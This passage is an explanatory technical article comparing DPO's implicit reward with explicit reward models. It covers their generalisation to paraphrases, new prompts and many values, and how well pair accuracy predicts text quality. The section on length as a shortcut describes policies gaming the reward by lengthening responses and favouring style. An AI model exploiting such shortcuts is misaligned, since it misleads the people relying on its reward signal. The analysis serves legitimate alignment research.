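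Their fix applies the logistic loss to this difference, so that training concentrates on pairs in the wrong order. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this improved the ordering by up to 15% at similar or better accuracy. DPO's logistic loss does not necessarily have this effect, because it compares changes from the reference policy rather than the probabilities themselves.

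## Does the classifier generalise to new responses and prompts?

A DPO policy is also a reward model, since its implicit reward can score any response to any prompt. Developers can train an explicit reward model from the same network, with the same pairs and logistic loss. The two models differ only in how they compute the score, yet they often disagree about responses outside the training data. Researchers usually compare them by pair accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward.

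### Two scores from one network

An explicit reward model takes the hidden embedding at the end of the response, or hidden state $h$, and multiplies it by a trained vector $v$:

$$r_{\text{EX}}(x,y) = \langle v,\, h(x,y)\rangle$$

The implicit reward adds up one term per token, which measures how much better the policy predicts that token than the reference policy does. Each term depends on the hidden state just before the token and on the token's output vector. The explicit model instead scores a response after the network has read all of it.

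Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. In three of their five settings, they trained on one preference dataset and tested on five others. In the fourth, the prompts stayed the same but newer models wrote the test responses. In the fifth, models trained on summaries of Reddit posts were tested on summaries of news articles.

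On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. Across all five settings, the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst. These differences are modest, and the training runs also differed, with the explicit models trained for one epoch and the DPO models for two at a lower learning rate. But the direction was consistent across three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

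### What one training step changes

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) look for the cause in how a single training step on one pair changes the reward of another response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. To keep the mathematics simple, they hold the hidden states fixed, so that training changes only $v$ in the explicit model and only the output vectors in the implicit one. The two models are then logistic regressions on different inputs.

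For the explicit model, the change in reward is

$$\Delta r_{\text{EX}}(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\,\big\langle h(\bar x,\bar y),\; h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong outcome. The reward rises if the new response's hidden state is more closely aligned with the chosen response's than with the rejected one's. The words matter only through the hidden states, which tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings.

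For the implicit reward, the change to first order is

$$\Delta r_{\text{IM}}(\bar x,\bar y) \approx \eta\, g\,\beta^2\,\big[S(y_w) - S(y_l)\big], \qquad S(y) = \sum_{k,l}\rho_{kl}(y)\,\big\langle h(\bar x,\bar y_{<k}),\; h(x,y_{<l})\big\rangle$$

The sum compares every token position $k$ in the new response with every position $l$ in the training response, and $<k$ means the tokens before position $k$. Each comparison has a coefficient that depends on the actual tokens:

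$$\rho_{kl}(y) = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = y_l] - \pi(\bar y_k|x,y_{<l}) - \pi(y_l|\bar x,\bar y_{<k}) + \big\langle \pi(\cdot|\bar x,\bar y_{<k}),\, \pi(\cdot|x,y_{<l})\big\rangle$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The next two are the probabilities of each token in the other's place, and the last measures how similar the two next-token distributions are. The coefficient is positive when the tokens match but can be negative when they differ, most likely when either token would fit well in the other's place. Training on a chosen response can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase.

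Suppose a prompt has four one-word answers, and DPO takes a step on the pair "Yes" over "No". The table shows the change in each answer's log-probability, leaving out the factor common to all four changes.

| Answer | Probability before | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.4 | +0.8 |
| Sure | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| No | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Nope | 0.1 | −0.2 |

For "Sure", the coefficient is $0 - 0.3 - 0.4 + 0.3 = -0.4$ against "Yes" and $0 - 0.3 - 0.2 + 0.3 = -0.2$ against "No". Subtracting the second from the first gives a change of −0.2 in the log-probability of "Sure". The step raises the score of "Yes" by 1, lowers that of "No" by 1, and leaves the other two scores unchanged. Because "Yes" was more likely than "No", the probabilities would then add up to more than one, and rescaling them lowers every log-probability by 0.2. "Sure" and "Nope" fall by the same amount, so the model learns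 nothing from this step about which of them is better.

An explicit reward model can generalise better because its network processes "Sure" before scoring it. Suppose the hidden states after the answers are (1, 0.2) for "Yes", (−1, 0.1) for "No", (0.9, −0.1) for "Sure" and (−0.8, 0.3) for "Nope". The same step then raises the reward of "Sure" by 1.79 and lowers the reward of "Nope" by 1.57.

### The theorem on unseen tokens

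Razin and colleagues prove this for the case where hidden states are fixed, each training response is a single token, the learning rate is small, and both models can fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent then brings the training loss of both models to zero. But on pairs of single-token responses that never appeared in training, the implicit reward has an accuracy of exactly 0.5 at every step. This comes from ties rather than random guessing. All implicit rewards start at zero and training never changes the gap between two unseen tokens, so every such pair stays tied, and a tie counts as half correct.

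The explicit model's vector $v$ turns towards the direction that separates the chosen and rejected hidden states by the widest margin. After enough training, the model correctly ranks every new pair that this direction ranks correctly. If the hidden states don't reflect the meaning of the responses, the explicit model may do no better than the implicit one.

The complete failure depends on the hidden states being fixed. In ordinary training, a step on "Yes" over "No" also moves the prompt's hidden state towards the output vector of "Yes", and "Sure" gains from this if its output vector is similar. Razin and colleagues acknowledge the extra terms from the moving hidden states, but argue from experiments with full training that they don't cancel the effect.

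### Paraphrases

One of those experiments used statements that a model could agree or disagree with. The researchers wrote four responses expressing agreement, which were always the chosen ones, and four expressing disagreement. They trained four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and tested them on the original responses and on paraphrases.

| Responses | Prompts | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
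|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training | 1 | 1 |
| Original | New | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrased | Training | 1 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased | New | 1 | 0.019 |

The implicit reward ranked every pair correctly on new prompts but ranked nearly all the paraphrased pairs the wrong way round. Its accuracy on the paraphrases was 0.02, much worse than guessing. The negative coefficients can explain this, since they push down paraphrases of the chosen responses and push up paraphrases of the rejected ones. The training data contained only eight different responses, so a model could succeed by recognising exact strings. The experiment therefore demonstrates the mechanism clearly but gives little evidence of how large the effect would be in a varied dataset.

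### Six models on real preference data

Razin and colleagues then trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. They tested a shift in wording by having GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish, and a shift in subject by using mathematics and code. They repeated the comparison with models trained on RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems. This time they used the mathematics part of RewardBench for the shift in wording, and chat and code for the shift in subject.

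| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The mathematics results fit the theory well. Both models were nearly perfect on pairs from the same source, but the implicit reward's accuracy fell almost to chance when the wording changed. The chat results are less clear, because rewording and translation lowered the explicit model's accuracy by 8.7 points and the implicit model's by only 4.4. The implicit reward was still less accurate on reworded responses, mainly because it was already 10.6 points behind on ordinary test pairs. The researchers attribute this gap to wording too,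 since new pairs from the same source express similar content in different words. This is plausible, but anything else that makes implicit rewards less accurate would produce the same pattern.

The implicit reward was almost 10 points better when models trained on chat judged mathematics and code. The paper doesn't settle why, but suggests that factors besides wording affect generalisation. The result also limits what one can conclude from Lin and colleagues, whose test sets covered chat, instruction following and summaries but not code or reasoning. The two papers' results also differ on ordinary test pairs from the training source, where Lin and colleagues found the two kinds of reward about equally accurate.

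The researchers also tested two simpler explanations, and the gap remained in both tests. The first is that an implicit reward uses the hidden states in the middle of a response, which may be misleading because they don't reflect its full meaning. To test this, they trained explicit models on all the intermediate hidden states. The second is that an implicit reward subtracts the reference policy's log-probability, so they trained implicit models without a reference policy.

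A third kind of reward model takes the prompt and response, followed by a question such as whether the answer is correct, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This reward is also a token probability, but it generalised like the explicit one. This also suggests that the weakness comes from scoring a response by the probabilities of its own tokens.

### Is the problem that writing is harder than judging?

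A rival explanation for pair accuracy uses Swamy and colleagues' argument that judging is simpler than writing. Raising a response's implicit reward means raising its probability relative to the reference policy, so the network seems to have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, makes this argument and reports that generating high-quality answers is generally harder than telling good ones from bad, and that fitting the DPO objective takes more model capacity.

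The workshop paper also attributes slow learning to the large vocabulary, in which most tokens are rare. It proposes removing the softmax, the step that turns token scores into probabilities that sum to one. In the four-word example, this would remove the fall of 0.2 in the log-probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope", but it would not help the model tell the two words apart as long as the hidden states are fixed.

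Razin and colleagues argue that a policy doesn't have to learn to generate correct responses before its implicit reward can distinguish them from incorrect ones. Suppose each prompt has a set of correct responses. We can multiply the reference probability of each correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leave the others unchanged, and then rescale. The resulting policy's implicit reward is higher by $\delta$ for every correct response than for any incorrect one, but its total probability of generating a correct response is at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the reference policy's.

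With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy generated a correct answer once in $10^{12}$ attempts, the new policy would do so about once in 45 million. It would classify without error but still almost never generate a correct answer. The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that a given network can represent it or that training will find it.

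An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles suggests that training can produce a classifier that generalises to new prompts. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists believe that no fast method can find a valid one in every network that has one. The researchers trained the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on pairs of one valid and one invalid route. On new networks, the implicit reward was higher for the valid route 99.3% of the time, and the explicit reward 98.0% of the time. The DPO policy wrote no valid routes, even for networks from its training data.

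This is compatible with the argument by Shi and colleagues that a policy's token probabilities have to reflect what may follow, because the policy in the proof hardly has to plan if correct answers are very rare. Until a route is nearly complete, the reference policy has almost no chance of finishing it correctly, so the best token probabilities barely differ from the reference policy's. Most of the implicit reward comes from the last few tokens, where the network can check the route instead of having to find one.

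The experiment shows that difficulty in writing doesn't always reduce pair accuracy. It used one artificial task with clear right and wrong answers, and a small model with enough capacity for that task, so it doesn't refute the workshop paper's claim about capacity. It also doesn't refute Swamy and colleagues, whose evidence concerned the quality of the policies' text. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing may explain why DPO policies do worse than two-stage ones, but they object to using it to explain why implicit rewards are less accurate.

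### New prompts and many values

In the agree/disagree experiment, the implicit reward failed on new responses but not on new prompts. Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, analyse the easier case, in which the prompts are new but the responses are familiar. They also train only the output layer and use single-token responses. The reward gap $r_j$ of any pair then grows at a rate proportional to

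$$\frac{\beta^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(-r_i)\; s_{ij}\;\langle h_i, h_j\rangle$$

where $N$ is the number of training pairs and $h_i$ is the hidden state of prompt $i$. The factor $s_{ij}$ is 2 if pairs $i$ and $j$ have the same chosen and the same rejected response, −2 if these are swapped, and 0 if the two pairs have no response in common. A new prompt therefore benefits from training pairs that have similar prompts and the same preference. When no responses overlap, the training data have no effect on the gap, as in the theorem on unseen tokens.

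Im and Li then assume that the data cover $K$ human values, such as caution about risk. Each value has two clusters of prompts, one of statements that agree with the value and one of statements that go against it. The centres of the two clusters lie in opposite directions from a shared point, and different values use directions at right angles to each other. All the prompts in a cluster have the same chosen and rejected response. With $Q$ training examples per cluster, they prove that the share of new pairs that the implicit reward gets wrong is at most

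$$2KQ^2 e^{-Q/45}$$

after a set amount of training. The number of examples needed per cluster grows only with the logarithm of $K$. These are the sizes at which the bound falls to 5%:

| Values $K$ | Examples per cluster $Q$ | Total pairs $2KQ$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 764 | 1,528 |
| 10 | 880 | 17,600 |
| 100 | 995 | 199,000 |

Going from 10 values to 100 adds only 115 examples per cluster, but each new value needs two clusters of its own, so the total number of examples grows slightly faster than the number of values. A large dataset may still have too few examples of a rare value. Training also has to last longer, because each value supplies only $1/K$ of the examples and reward gaps therefore grow at a rate proportional to $1/K$.

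The figures show how the requirement grows, but they are a poor guide to dataset size. The guarantee holds only with some probability, and with ten values the stated lower bound on that probability is above zero only when each cluster has more than 160,000 examples. The clusters must also be tight. A prompt's typical distance from its cluster's centre can be at most about 0.07, while the centres of a value's two clusters are 2 apart. The theorem also restricts how often different values can share the same response tokens.

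To test the predictions, Im and Li trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on up to 16 values from Anthropic's Persona dataset. Reward gaps grew more slowly when they trained on more values, whether they trained only the last layer or the whole network. Test error rose roughly linearly with the number of values in three models, with $R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99. Since the gaps on the training pairs also grew more slowly, part of the higher error probably comes from unfinished training rather than poor generalisation. The test prompts came from the same distribution as the training data, so the results don't show what happens with a value the model has never seen.

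### Length as a shortcut

A classifier can also rank pairs correctly for a bad reason. If annotators tend to choose longer answers, a model can lower its loss by favouring length, but this pushes it towards the wrong choice when the longer answer is worse. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization: Datasets, Theories, Variants, and Applications* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues), which covers work up to September 2025, reports that models use length and style as shortcuts under both explicit and implicit rewards.

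With an implicit reward, the policy can learn the shortcut by stopping less often. Suppose the reference policy ends its text with probability 0.01 after each token, so its responses average about 100 tokens. If the policy halves this probability and changes nothing else, its responses average about 200 tokens. Each time a response continues after a token, its log-ratio now rises by $\log(0.995/0.99) \approx 0.005$. A 400-token response continues 300 more times than a 100-token one, so its log-ratio is 1.5 higher. At $\beta = 0.1$, the classifier predicts that the longer response wins 54% of the time.

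The end of each response has become less likely, but both responses end exactly once, so this decrease cancels in the reward gap. Even if the policy never stopped, the predicted win rate of the longer response would be only 57%. So if annotators preferred the longer response 60% of the time and the policy could change only its stopping probability, the loss would keep falling as that probability approached zero. A real policy can also fit the preference through its choice of words, but a mild preference for length in the data can lead to much longer text.

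This is consistent with the increase in output length that Guo and colleagues saw with DPO and Zhao and colleagues saw with SLiC-HF, but those results don't measure how much of a classifier's accuracy comes from length. A developer can estimate that by measuring accuracy separately on pairs where the chosen response is shorter. A classifier that relies heavily on length will do much worse on those pairs.

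Correcting for length may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that removing a single bias redirects the optimisation pressure to other biases, and extends the argument to DPO. A developer can correct an explicit reward before training a policy on it, but DPO's implicit reward exists only once the policy has been trained. The correction therefore has to go into the data or the loss. SimPO, for example, changes the loss by averaging the log-probabilities of a response's tokens instead of summing them.

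### Does pair accuracy predict the quality of the text?

Reward-model benchmarks measure how well a model ranks responses that already exist. *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, reports pair accuracy and also how often a model picks the best of several candidates:

| Scoring model | Pair accuracy | Best of several |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 70.0% | 49.2% |
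| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.0% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B | 64.7% | 42.1% |
| InternLM2 7B Reward | 61.9% | 38.2% |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO, implicit reward | 55.4% | 31.1% |

These five models rank in the same order on both measures, so pair accuracy is a reasonable guide to how well a model will select among candidates. The table does not isolate the effect of the implicit reward, because the other four are purpose-built reward models trained on different data. It also doesn't measure how well the Tülu model writes.

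Some evaluations don't measure the implicit reward. According to *Reward Auditor* (2025), evaluators who lack the reference model set its probability to 1 for every response, so the score depends only on the policy's probability. This can reverse a result, as in the earlier example of a training step, where the implicit reward ranked the pair correctly but the policy's probability alone ranks it wrongly.

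A reward model's accuracy affects the final policy when the model labels new responses during training. Lin and colleagues tested this with iterative DPO on Gemma 2B, labelling each round's responses with either an explicit reward model or the DPO policy's implicit reward. After the first round of ordinary DPO, the policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 10.1% on AlpacaEval. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9% with explicit labels and 11.1% with implicit ones. The explicit reward model was the more accurate of the two, but the test covered only one small model and one benchmark.

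A more accurate reward model doesn't always lead to a better policy. The size of its reward gaps also matters, because reinforcement learning progresses slowly when different responses get nearly equal rewards. Razin and colleagues found that explicit reward models produced larger gaps in all six comparisons, after adjusting for the scale of the rewards. This may give two-stage RLHF an advantage that pair accuracy does not measure.

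A DPO policy can rank new pairs accurately and still write bad responses. The policy in the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly but wrote no valid routes. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, attribute part of the mismatch to the first tokens of a response, which affect generation more than the implicit reward reflects. If the reference policy starts with a good opening 10% of the time, raising the log-probability of that opening by 2 makes it appear 74% of the time. Raising the log-probability of a later token in the same response by 2 changes the implicit reward by the same amount, but can affect at most the 10% of outputs that start with the good opening.
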